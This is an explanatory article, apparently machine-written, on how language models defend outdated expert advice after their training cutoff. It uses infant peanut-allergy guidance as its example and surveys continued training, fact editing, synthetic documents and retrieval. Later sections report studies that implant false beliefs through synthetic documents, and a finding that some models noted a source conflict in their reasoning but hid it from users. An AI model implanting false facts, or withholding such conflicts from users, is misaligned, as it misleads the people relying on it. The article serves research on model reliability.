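# When AI Models Defend What Experts No Longer Believe

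## Training cutoffs and how expert consensus changes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them medical, legal and scientific questions every day. Developers train each model on an enormous body of text gathered up to a certain date. After that date, experts reach some conclusions that contradict the text. The model may then defend a superseded answer, meaning one that experts or an official body have since replaced or withdrawn.

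Outdated answers can make up a large share of a model's mistakes. In July 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy without giving them web search. It could classify 153 of the 571 wrong answers by origin. Of those, 66% stated an Australian rule that had since changed, 22% stated another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that no rule contains. These shares may not hold for the other 418 wrong answers.

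### How a model acquires facts

A model's output depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program has the model predict each next word in passages of text, then shifts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. Facts enter the weights as a by-product, so after enough passages in which "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" a high probability in that position.

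*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked how a model gains and loses facts during training. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open research model, and inserted invented passages that the model could not have seen before, including one about a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon. After every training step, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right words in a fill-in-the-blank sentence. This probability jumped when a passage appeared and fell as training continued on other text. When they inserted a passage ten times, 100 steps apart, the small gains added up. Exact repeats produced bigger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and the two ended at about the same level.

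This procedure does not check whether a passage is true or still accepted. A web page from 2001 and one from 2021 change the weights by the same rule, and the model has more chances to learn a claim that appears many times than one that appears twice. It is less clear how far this explains why models repeat outdated answers, because Chang and colleagues used small models, with one and seven billion weights, and nothing in the training text contradicted their invented facts.

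A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, no text was gathered for its main training. Developers do not always report one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) give December 2023 as the reported cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, but they had no exact date for two other families they tested, Qwen2.5 and MedGemma. A reported cutoff is also only an outer limit, because a model's knowledge of a source may best match an earlier version of it.

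Answering questions doesn't change a model's weights, so they stay the same after release unless developers train the model further. A user can correct a model, and it can use the correction for the rest of that conversation, but the weights stay the same for the next user. Changing them requires more training and testing, so developers usually work on a successor instead while the older model stays in use. Ahmed and colleagues published their tests of Llama 3.1 in September 2026, two years and nine months after its training cutoff. A model's memory, which research papers call "parametric knowledge", is what it can answer from its weights alone. Many products supplement memory by fetching documents when a user asks a question.

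### Five ways to fall out of step

Expert consensus is the view shared by most specialists who know the current evidence. Nobody publishes the consensus itself, so people infer it from other documents. In medicine, these are mainly systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to search for all the studies on a question and assess them together. In a clinical guideline, a panel turns such evidence into recommendations. Five events can make a model's answers differ from the consensus, and they require different corrections.

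The simplest change in expert consensus is a reversal. Experts believe that a treatment works, and then better evidence shows that it does not. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) draws on a catalogue of 395 medical reversals from the journal *eLife*. One entry concerns locked boxes for storing pesticides, which the World Health Organization had advocated in farming areas of Asia where self-poisoning is common. In law, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, ending four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

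More often, a panel keeps a recommendation but changes its scope. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and sorted 1,709 revisions into 12 kinds. Additions were the most common, at 541. Other revisions changed a dose, a threshold or the strength of the advice, or restricted which patients it applied to. A narrowed recommendation is difficult for a model because the old answer is still correct for some patients. Zeng and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, both the old recommendation and the updated guideline text. It kept outdated content in 9.2% of its answers where the panel had restricted which patients were eligible, compared with 3.0% where the panel had added something new.

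A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, usually for serious error or misconduct. The paper normally stays online under a notice, and the articles that cited it in good faith also remain. A retraction can come years before or after expert consensus changes. *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine and autism in 2010, long after specialists had rejected the link. A retraction also does not always overturn the paper's conclusion, because other studies may support it independently.

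In a fourth kind of case, specialists disagreed or admitted they didn't know the answer until a decisive result came in. A model trained on text from before that result will still describe the question as open, which sounds cautious but is just as out of date.

An official body may change its statement when most specialists have not changed their view. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on autism to question its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism, and the main American medical societies objected. A model that always treated the newest official statement as the expert view would misreport what most specialists think.

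### Peanuts and infants

Expert advice on peanut allergy changed twice in under twenty years. British guidance from 1998, quoted in *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*, was that infants with a family history of allergy "should avoid peanuts until 3 years". The American Academy of Pediatrics gave the same advice in 2000. According to a comparison in *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction* (2012), the Academy advised delaying dairy products for high-risk infants until age one, eggs until two, and peanuts, nuts and fish until three, and presented no evidence for the delays.

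In January 2008 the Academy replaced that statement with a clinical report, *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease*, which found little evidence that delaying such foods beyond four to six months prevents allergy. The report withdrew the old advice but did not recommend introducing the foods early. Many doctors kept giving the old advice. *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction* surveyed British Columbia practitioners in mid-2010 and found that peanut and egg were still the foods pediatricians most often advised parents to delay.

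Meanwhile, a group in London had noticed that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. Israeli infants typically started eating peanut foods at about seven months, while British infants at the time ate none in their first year. *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) tested whether eating peanut early protects against the allergy. The trial, known as LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy), enrolled 640 infants aged four to eleven months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and randomly assigned them to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week or to avoid peanut until the age of five. The researchers then fed nearly all of the children peanut under supervision to see who reacted.

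Among children whose skin test for peanut was negative at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut were allergic at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it. Among children with a weakly positive test, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. The families knew which group they were in, and the trial ran at a single site, but families' hopes could have little effect on a supervised feeding test, and the differences were very large. Du Toit and colleagues had described the choice between early exposure and avoidance as an open question, and their result settled it for high-risk infants.

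The formal guideline, *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017), took almost two more years. Staff of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases screened 1,506 abstracts, a panel of 26 specialists graded the 18 most relevant publications, and the institute took public comments on a draft for 45 days. The panel recommended peanut-containing food as early as four to six months for infants with severe eczema or egg allergy, with allergy testing strongly considered first. For infants with milder eczema, it advised starting at around six months. Before the guideline came out, nine international professional societies had already issued a joint statement on how to apply the LEAP findings. By 2021, new guidelines extended early introduction to nearly all infants, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia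 (2025). The hospital's researchers found that diagnosed peanut allergy fell from 0.79% to 0.45% of the children in their records after the advice changed. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the decline is consistent with the trial's results.

Suppose a parent asks a model when a baby with severe eczema and an allergic father may first eat peanut. A model trained mostly on text from 2000 to 2007 would answer "not before the age of three", and could correctly cite the American Academy of Pediatrics. If most of the text dated from 2008 to 2014, the model would likely answer that there is no good evidence for waiting, and that nobody yet knows whether starting early helps. A model trained mostly on text from after 2017 would give the present advice, which is to have the baby assessed and start at four to six months. Each answer matches what a careful doctor might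 have said at the time, but the first one does harm today. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* reports that, across the whole LEAP trial, 17.2% of the children who avoided peanut became allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of those who ate it. That is roughly one additional allergic child for every seven who avoided peanut.

Current models very probably get the peanut question right, since the newer advice has had years to spread. Ahmed and colleagues found that all 12 models they tested had perfect or near-perfect scores on medical reversals that predated training by years. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, 76% for GPT-4o and 64% for the smaller Llama 3.1. The researchers acknowledge that the recent questions may also have been inherently harder.

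### How long medical advice lasts

How often a model will have this problem depends on how quickly expert advice goes out of date. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Shekelle and colleagues surveyed the original panel members of 17 American guidelines and searched for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The team could not decide whether the remaining one was still valid. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years, and a tenth after 3.6 years.

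Systematic reviews age at a similar rate. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures and looked for a "signal" that each needed updating, such as new information about harm or a change of at least half in the size of a main effect. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews had one within two years, and 7% already had one when they were published.

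In fast-moving fields, expert recommendations can change much sooner than the average of five or six years. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence kept under continuous review during the pandemic. Their median lifespan was 739 days, and only 335 days for those about drugs. An earlier analysis of the institute's ordinary guidelines found a median of 60 months. The pandemic figures treat some purely editorial changes as the end of a recommendation's life, so they overstate how quickly the medical substance changed.

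The same caution applies to all of these numbers, because "needs updating" is a much weaker verdict than "reversed". In Shekelle's scheme, even a major update meant only that new evidence called for new recommendations, which need not contradict the old ones. Bastian, Doust and colleagues (2019), in *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, looked at 177 reviews updated in 2003 by the Cochrane Collaboration, a large producer of systematic reviews. Conclusions changed in a major way in 2.8% of them, about five reviews. That figure covers a single round of updating, so the share that changes over a review's whole life must be higher. Still, a model a few years past its cutoff will probably be incomplete or imprecise on many medical questions and wrong on far fewer. Those errors matter most when the old advice causes the condition it was meant to prevent, as happened with peanuts.

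People who build and study these models disagree about the remedy. Some would train on newer text so that the model's memory is more current. Others would have the model look up current sources and rely less on memory. They also disagree about whether the model should defer to current experts, whatever its training text contained, or judge the evidence for itself, even if it then disagrees with them. Much of the disagreement depends on questions that researchers can test, including whether old answers survive because of the cutoff date or because older text outweighs newer text, whether models recognise retracted studies, and whether search corrects an outdated model or retrieves more outdated pages. The hardest question is whether anyone can distinguish outdated knowledge from the dissent of someone who knows the experts' current evidence and reasons and is not persuaded.

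## The case for training on fresher text

The main argument for training on fresher text is that a model draws on what it learned in training for every answer, including the many that neither the user nor the model has a reason to check. A parent might ask for a week of meals for a ten-month-old with eczema without mentioning allergy guidelines. If the model learned mainly from advice written in 2000, the menu will leave out peanut, and nothing in the request would prompt a search. Better training could correct errors like this one, which looking things up can correct only when someone thinks to check.

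### How frozen models decay

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind measured how quickly a language model becomes outdated. They trained two copies of a model with 287 million weights on equal amounts of text. One copy's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both copies on documents from those two years, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. The outdated copy's perplexity was 6% higher on one collection of news articles, 8% higher on abstracts of scientific papers and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened with later test documents. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle.

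Giving the model 60% more weights improved its predictions overall but did not slow their decay, and by late 2019 the smaller model trained on recent text beat it. These models were tiny by present standards, so the percentages will not carry over to current ones, but extra weights still cannot supply information about an event that the training text never mentions.

Missing text is only part of the problem. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found in *Set the Clock* that a model can hold a newer answer and still give an older one. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Without naming a year, they put the test questions to Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights and a training cutoff of September 2022. They then scored its replies against each year's correct answers on word overlap, from 0 to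 100. The replies matched the 2019 answers best. They scored 17.2 against the 2022 answers, and 55.9 when a match with any year's answer counted.

That gap exaggerates the problem, since each test question had about 17 different answers, giving a reply many chances to match one. Changing the prompt gave clearer evidence. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples raised the 2022 score to 27.4 without changing the weights, so at least some of the newer answers were already stored in the model.

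### Continued training on newer text

Training a large model from scratch is very expensive, but developers can instead continue training from an existing model's weights. They collect text from after the model's cutoff, filter out poor pages and run the same next-word training on the rest. They then repeat the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

Training a model on new text risks damaging its older knowledge. A model stores many facts in the same weights, so adjusting them to add one fact disturbs others. When Lazaridou and colleagues kept updating their stale model on incoming articles, it became outdated more slowly but got worse at predicting older text. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes more than 150 experiments that trained models on successive monthly web crawls. Models trained only on the newest crawl lost much of their ability to predict earlier ones. The remedy was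 to mix older text back in, a method called replay.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) obtained a more encouraging result in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They continued training six open models, with one to eight billion weights, on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff, then asked the models questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after the cutoff, and the average gain was 4.3 points out of 100. Five also improved on events from before the cutoff, with an average gain of 2.7 points across the six. Scores on thirteen general tests barely changed. The method also needed little computing power by the standards of the field. Each run fitted on a single machine with eight processors, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training. A carefully filtered set of six billion tokens (words or word fragments) worked about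 as well as a looser set of 40 billion.

Those averages obscure many losses. For every ten answers that a model newly got right, it got roughly six wrong that it had previously got right. Some of these changes must come from guessing, particularly on true-or-false questions, but the pattern held across 191 comparisons, and no setting produced large gains with almost no losses. The benefit also varied between models. OLMo2 7B gained 12 points on true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, while Llama 3.1 8B, which had seen more than three times as much text in its original training, gained 2. Six models are too few to establish that heavy training makes a model harder to update, but if it does, the commercial models that most people use may gain less than these averages suggest.

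Fresh crawls also contain old advice. About 60 to 70% of the addresses in the newer crawls had appeared in earlier ones, which probably explains why old knowledge survived so well. But outdated pages carry over too, and a filter based on crawl date will not remove a page that still has the old advice that parents wait until age three. The news questions could not show whether a revised recommendation displaces the old one.

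Developers normally shuffle documents from all years together, but they could also train on them in date order. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compared the two methods, using models of 110 million weights, and counted the further training steps needed to replace one fact with another. The model trained in date order needed 53 steps and the shuffled one 89. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers trained a small Llama model on six sets of names, one after another, and found that its internal activations lined up in the order of training. After 30 further passes through all six sets shuffled together, a simple classifier could still tell earlier material from later about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained in date order might therefore retain some signal of which of two answers is newer, though both experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones.

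### Tuning a model to a target year

If a model has already learned the newer answer, training it on more text may be unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 answer with what it had learned most recently, which they call temporal alignment. They first asked it each training question ten times, naming the target year in the prompt. They kept the 5,000 questions on which its replies came closest to that year's correct answer, so that training would bring out existing knowledge rather than teach new facts. They then removed every mention of the year and trained the model on those questions and answers. Finally, they tested it on 9,000 other questions from different Wikipedia pages.

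Tuning the model to 2022 raised its score for that year from 17.2 to 27.9, a relative gain of 62%. Training on answers from randomly chosen years did not have this effect, so the gain did not come only from learning the test's format. A variant handled gaps in the model's knowledge better. For each question, the researchers found the latest year up to 2022 whose answer the model could produce, and trained it to state that year before answering. This version scored lower for 2022, at 25.7, but gave more answers that had been correct at some time.

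Tuning raises the score to 27.9, nearly the same as the 27.4 achieved with the prompt. Tuning is more convenient, because users rarely write "as of 2022" in their questions, but 27.9 is still low. Tuning the model to 2019 worked better than tuning it to 2022, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to how little text about the latest years exists when training ends.

Later researchers looked for ways to get the same effect without retraining. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) describes adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activations while it answers. In its example, an early Llama model named Malcolm Turnbull as Australia's prime minister, although it could name Scott Morrison for 2022 when prompted carefully.

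Other work casts doubt on whether a model has a single internal sense of the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models what year it was. They also gave them openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next verb was in the past tense. In 13 models that had not yet been through assistant training, the year at which the tense switched was on average within ten months of the training cutoff, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that factual answers come from years earlier. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the year that models reported in 94.6% of cases but changed the verb tenses in only 1.7%. Training on text with shifted years moved the tenses to the target in one model out of eight. Telling a model today's date can therefore correct the year it reports without necessarily updating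 everything that depends on the date.

### Changing one fact at a time

A developer who knows exactly which answer is wrong can try to edit it. Editing programs represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "peanut", "earliest age for high-risk infants" and "three years". The program finds which internal values carry the answer when the model processes the subject. It computes the values that would produce the new object, then adjusts a few blocks of weights so that the subject produces those values, while changing the model's output about other subjects as little as possible.

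Even if the edit succeeds and the model now gives four to six months as the age to introduce peanut to an infant with severe eczema, it may still leave peanut off the ten-month-old's menu. It may tell the parents of a two-year-old who has never eaten peanut that there is no hurry, or omit the allergy testing that the 2017 panel wanted doctors to consider first. It may also keep recommending delays for egg and fish, advice the American Academy of Pediatrics dropped in the same 2008 report. Some related advice should stay the same, such as the warning against whole nuts, which small children can choke on whatever their risk of allergy.

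RippleEdits, a test that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, measures this kind of spread. It contains about 5,000 edits with 10 to 15 follow-up questions each, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). After an edit that gives a woman a new brother, one question might ask who his sister is, and another where the woman's brother was born. Other questions check that facts that should not change have stayed the same. The survey reports that methods that edit weights average below 50%.

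Newer methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) compares three of them on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. Two of the three answered every reworded version of the edited fact correctly, so the edits themselves had worked. But the three methods scored between 19% and 26% on direct logical consequences, and between 26% and 50% on questions that combined the new fact with another fact about its object. Even these figures may overstate how well the methods work. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that in 31.9% of the follow-up questions in its test set, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can answer correctly by copying. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the test to two models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. Those models scored 33% and 50% on logical consequences, but the comparison used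 only nine and eight edited facts.

A likely explanation is that the model never derived the menu from the age rule. It learned rules, menus and clinic leaflets from separate passages, so changing one association does not change the others.

### Writing new documents for the model

Synthetic-document training avoids this problem by also supplying the new fact's consequences. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and commentaries that all take the fact for granted, and developers train on them as if they were ordinary web text. For peanuts, the set could include menus, leaflets and answers to worried parents. The experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) typically used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens for a single fact.

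*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested several versions of such documents to find out what makes the method work. Consistency between documents and clear repetition of the new fact mattered most, and realism mattered much less. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made little difference, although replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect somewhat. This is convenient for a developer with a correct update, but the method offers no protection against an incorrect one. The study itself implanted false statements, so someone still has to decide what the current answer is.

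The best evidence for putting facts in the weights comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which trained 25 models on one false fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact, and compared them with models that received the fact in the prompt. When a user argued back over several turns, models abandoned facts from the prompt more easily than facts they had been trained on. This was true even of a model specially trained to accept facts from its prompt. A parent who insists on the old peanut advice might therefore talk a model out of a correction that exists only in its prompt. The persistence of trained facts would become a drawback the next time experts changed their minds.

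### How old the newest text is

Developers now release leading models within about half a year of the training cutoff. The dates below cover four flagship models of 2026. The cutoffs for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a software directory, TrustList, in *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The release dates match OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cutoffs for the two earlier models come from the developers' own pages, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the date of the OpenAI model's launch, which was initially limited to selected customers, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable* gives the launch date of the earlier Claude model.

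| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Age of newest text at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months |

Six months is short compared with the lifespan of most medical advice, but not with that of recommendations on COVID-19 drugs. Models also stay in use well after release. According to TrustList, Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, when the model's newest training text will be more than 16 months old.

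### Out of date the next day

Critics object that no release schedule can keep up with experts, who may change their advice the day after a model comes out. Developers already work around this by adding later news to a model's standing instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced part of the instructions Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5. They include a notice about a suspension of access to Anthropic models under US export controls, and explain that the model has no other knowledge of these events because they came after its training cutoff. Anthropic can do this for one piece of news about itself, but not for every revised guideline.

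Defenders of fresher training accept the point but reply that a model still needs sound background knowledge to understand what it looks up. Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments offer some support. They tested words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The stale model's perplexity on such words was 695 at their first appearance in an article and 76 at their second, with the first still in its context. When the researchers also updated the model's weights on recent news, the second figure fell to 44.

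In another of their tests, however, fresher training text made no difference. When given news articles from 2009 and questions about them, a model whose training text ended in 2008 did exactly as well as one trained through 2009. But the answers could be copied straight from the articles, and the older model was only a year behind. Dai, Teehan and Ren, who built the daily-news test that Öncel and colleagues later used, found in 2025 that accuracy kept declining over time even when models could retrieve articles. Their test required forecasts, though, so the retrieved articles may not have contained the answers.

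Newer background knowledge probably matters most when a model has to draw its own conclusions from the page it retrieves. It needs little background knowledge to use a guideline that states the age for introducing peanut, but much more to interpret a trial report that lists allergy rates by skin-test result.

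## The case for looking up current sources

When a panel revises a guideline, it can put the new text online the same day, but a model's training data may not include it for a year or more. Supporters of looking things up would therefore put the current page in the model's prompt instead of changing the weights. This requires no training, so it cannot damage the model's existing knowledge, and a newer page can replace the old one when the advice changes again. Readers can also open the page and check it, which they cannot do with billions of weights.

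Some of these supporters want the model to follow the page whenever it contradicts the model's memory. Others want the model to weigh the two, because pages can also be wrong or outdated.

### From question to answer

The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program turns the user's question into a search query and sends it to a search engine or a private database. A second program ranks the matching documents by how relevant they seem and keeps the best few, often five to twenty. The first program then pastes passages from those documents into the prompt, next to the question. The model still writes its answer one word at a time, but the text it is continuing now includes the passages, so it is more likely to use their words.

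Old advice can get through at several of these steps. A parent's question about when babies can eat peanut can match a 2005 leaflet as closely as it matches the 2017 guideline. BM25, a common ranking method, scores a passage by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight, and the leaflet may contain them as often as the guideline does. Even if the ranking program puts the guideline first, the model may still answer from what it learned in training.

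### An early demonstration

An early test at Google showed how much search could help. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) collected 600 questions and used 500 for testing. The test questions fell into four equal groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year, and those that rest on a false premise. The researchers searched Google for each question word for word and took a snippet from each result, along with its source and date. They then gave GPT-4 five worked examples, followed by the ten newest snippets, ordered from oldest to newest.

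GPT-4's training text ended in 2021. In April 2023 it answered 28.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 75.6% with the search results. On questions whose answers change over several years, which most resemble expert advice, its score rose from 4.0% to 77.6%. The grading was strict and gave no credit for a refusal or for an answer with any false or outdated detail. When the graders considered only the main answer, GPT-4's overall score rose from 46.4% to 77.8% with search, which is probably a fairer measure of what search added.

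A single search result provided about two-thirds of the benefit. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with fifteen. Sorting the snippets by date instead of shuffling them added only about two points. Google's answer box or top snippet was right 39.6% of the time, so GPT-4 was doing more than copying the first result. These figures are now old, and the questions were simple enough that a single search could often answer them.

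### Searching more than once

According to *ITER* (2026), early RAG systems typically searched once per question, while later ones such as WebGPT and ReAct let the model search repeatedly. *AgentIR* (2026) describes this approach, called agentic search, as a loop. At each turn, the model writes out some reasoning and then issues either a search query or a final answer. Any search results are added to the record it reads at the next turn. According to *SearchArt* (2026), commercial research tools, including OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research and Gemini Deep Research, combine repeated searching with planning.

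Searching more than once helps a model answer questions about advice that changes, because the first search might find only an older version. For example, a model that finds the 2017 peanut guideline can then search for revisions to it and find the broader advice that followed.

But the extra searches don't always bring new evidence. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) tested seven research agents and found that they often returned to relevant documents they had already seen instead of finding alternatives. An agent that starts with an old leaflet could spend its remaining searches on pages that agree with the leaflet. *SealQA* (2025) found that the leading models of 2025 were vulnerable to noisy search results even when they had search tools.

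Developers also have to tell an agent how to treat its prior knowledge. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) includes instructions for one research agent to refine its queries over many turns, then answer using only the documents it has retrieved and no prior knowledge.

### Letting the document win

People who favour telling models to look up current sources fear most that a model will find the right page and still give the old answer from memory. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving LLaMA, an early Meta model. The prompt contained a text listing Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA answered "Two".

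Their remedy, context-aware decoding, changes how the program chooses each word. The program runs the model twice at every step, once with the document and the question and once with the question alone. Let D be a word's probability with the document, and M its probability from memory alone. The word's new score is

score = D × (D / M)^α

and the program then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The fraction D / M is large for words that the document makes likelier and small for words that memory alone would have favoured. The number α sets the strength of the correction. At zero it has no effect, and Shi and colleagues used 1 when document and memory conflicted.

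Suppose a model is about to state the age for introducing peanut, and its next word will be either "three" (years) or "four" (to six months). In this invented example, the model gives "three" a probability of 90% and "four" 10% from memory. Adding the current guideline to the prompt changes these to 60% and 40%, so the old advice is still more likely. With α at 1, "three" scores 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.4 and "four" scores 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6. After rescaling, "four" has a probability of 80%, so the method can reverse an answer even when adding the guideline to the prompt only makes that answer less likely.

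Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with passages in which researchers had replaced the correct answer with a random name. A model that follows the passage should give the replacement. The 30-billion-weight LLaMA did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. FLAN-T5, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, gained much less, rising from 73.0% to 77.1%. This suggests that models with instruction training may need less help following the passage, although FLAN-T5 had also trained on the original questions, which complicates the comparison.

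Newer models can still resist documents that contradict them, at least in some tasks. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models faithfully report what a source claims. Claude Sonnet did so for 66.7% of the documents that opposed its own view, about 32 percentage points less than for documents that agreed with it. When it reasoned step by step first, the figure fell to 10.3%, because it often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. It was also suspicious of correct but counterintuitive claims. This matters for medical reversals, since advice to feed peanut to the infants most at risk of peanut allergy sounds wrong to anyone who learned the opposite. However, Claude was an extreme case, and reporting what a source claims is a different task from using it to answer a question.

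Context-aware decoding can also spoil correct answers. If the model would give the right answer without the passage, and the passage confirms it, D and M are nearly equal and the answer gets almost no boost. Words that were very improbable without the passage can then overtake it. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives an example in which the passage listed American Olympic hockey victories in 1960 and 1980. Asked for a year in which the team had won, Llama 3.1 answered "1960" with ordinary decoding. With context-aware decoding, it replied that the passage did not provide the answer.

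Lee and colleagues traced the problem to the comparison itself. Removing the passage also changes the instruction that refers to it, so the method mixes two effects. Their successor to context-aware decoding, factorized contrastive decoding, separates them by running the model on three prompts:

- the full prompt, which gives a word the probability D;
- the same prompt with the instruction reversed, so that the model should ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, which gives I;
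- the same prompt with a passage from an unrelated question, which gives P.

The new score is

log score = log D + 1.0 × (log D − log I) + 0.5 × (log D − log P)

The researchers weighted the instruction twice as heavily as the passage because they had already found that reversing the instruction mostly affected words where the passage and the model's memory conflicted. A large weight on the instruction therefore did little harm where the two agreed. Swapping the passage affected the model's words whether or not they agreed.

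Across six models, the new method raised scores by 7.2 points on passages that contradicted what the models had learned, and by 0.8 points on ordinary passages. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on the contradicting passages but lowered them by 2.1 on the ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, it made models get 7.1% of the answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right, compared with 3.7% for the new method. The new method needs about three times as much computing, and developers can apply it only to models whose word probabilities they can read.

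A more basic limitation of both methods is that they can lead a model to follow a false passage. Lee and colleagues counted it as a success when a model followed a passage they knew to be false, and they warn that their method makes models do the same in real use. They advise anyone who retrieves pages from sources outside their control to check the pages first.

### When the document is wrong

People who want the model to weigh its sources fear the opposite failure, a model that accepts whatever it is given. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) recall a well-known case from May 2024, when a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. The model had accurately repeated a joke from a forum thread.

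In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the documents, changing numbers to anything from a tenth to ten times the true value, moving dates by up to a century, and changing names slightly, significantly or comically. They asked six models each question with and without the document, to compare the answer from memory with the answer after reading.

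When GPT-4o's memory was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When its memory was wrong and the document was right, GPT-4o kept its own answer only 4.1% of the time. By this measure, the models of 2024 were far more likely to accept a false document than to reject a true one. Wu and colleagues deliberately included many false documents, so these figures do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

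The models were better at rejecting wild errors than modest ones. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine was 20 milligrams, while the reference answer was 30. It accepted documents that gave 30 and 45 but rejected one that gave 300. This kind of plausibility check would have protected people from the glue recipe, but it would work badly for reversals in expert advice. The correct change in the peanut advice, from "three years" to "four months", was ninefold, nearly as large as the most extreme alterations in the test.

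More recent models have the same weakness. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on health, psychology and economics questions they could reliably answer from memory, giving them a realistic document that argued for a wrong answer. The models mostly adopted the wrong answer, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the answer they remembered more often than the others. On these questions and two older sets, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict between the document and the model's memory. Those that did were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanations to the user.

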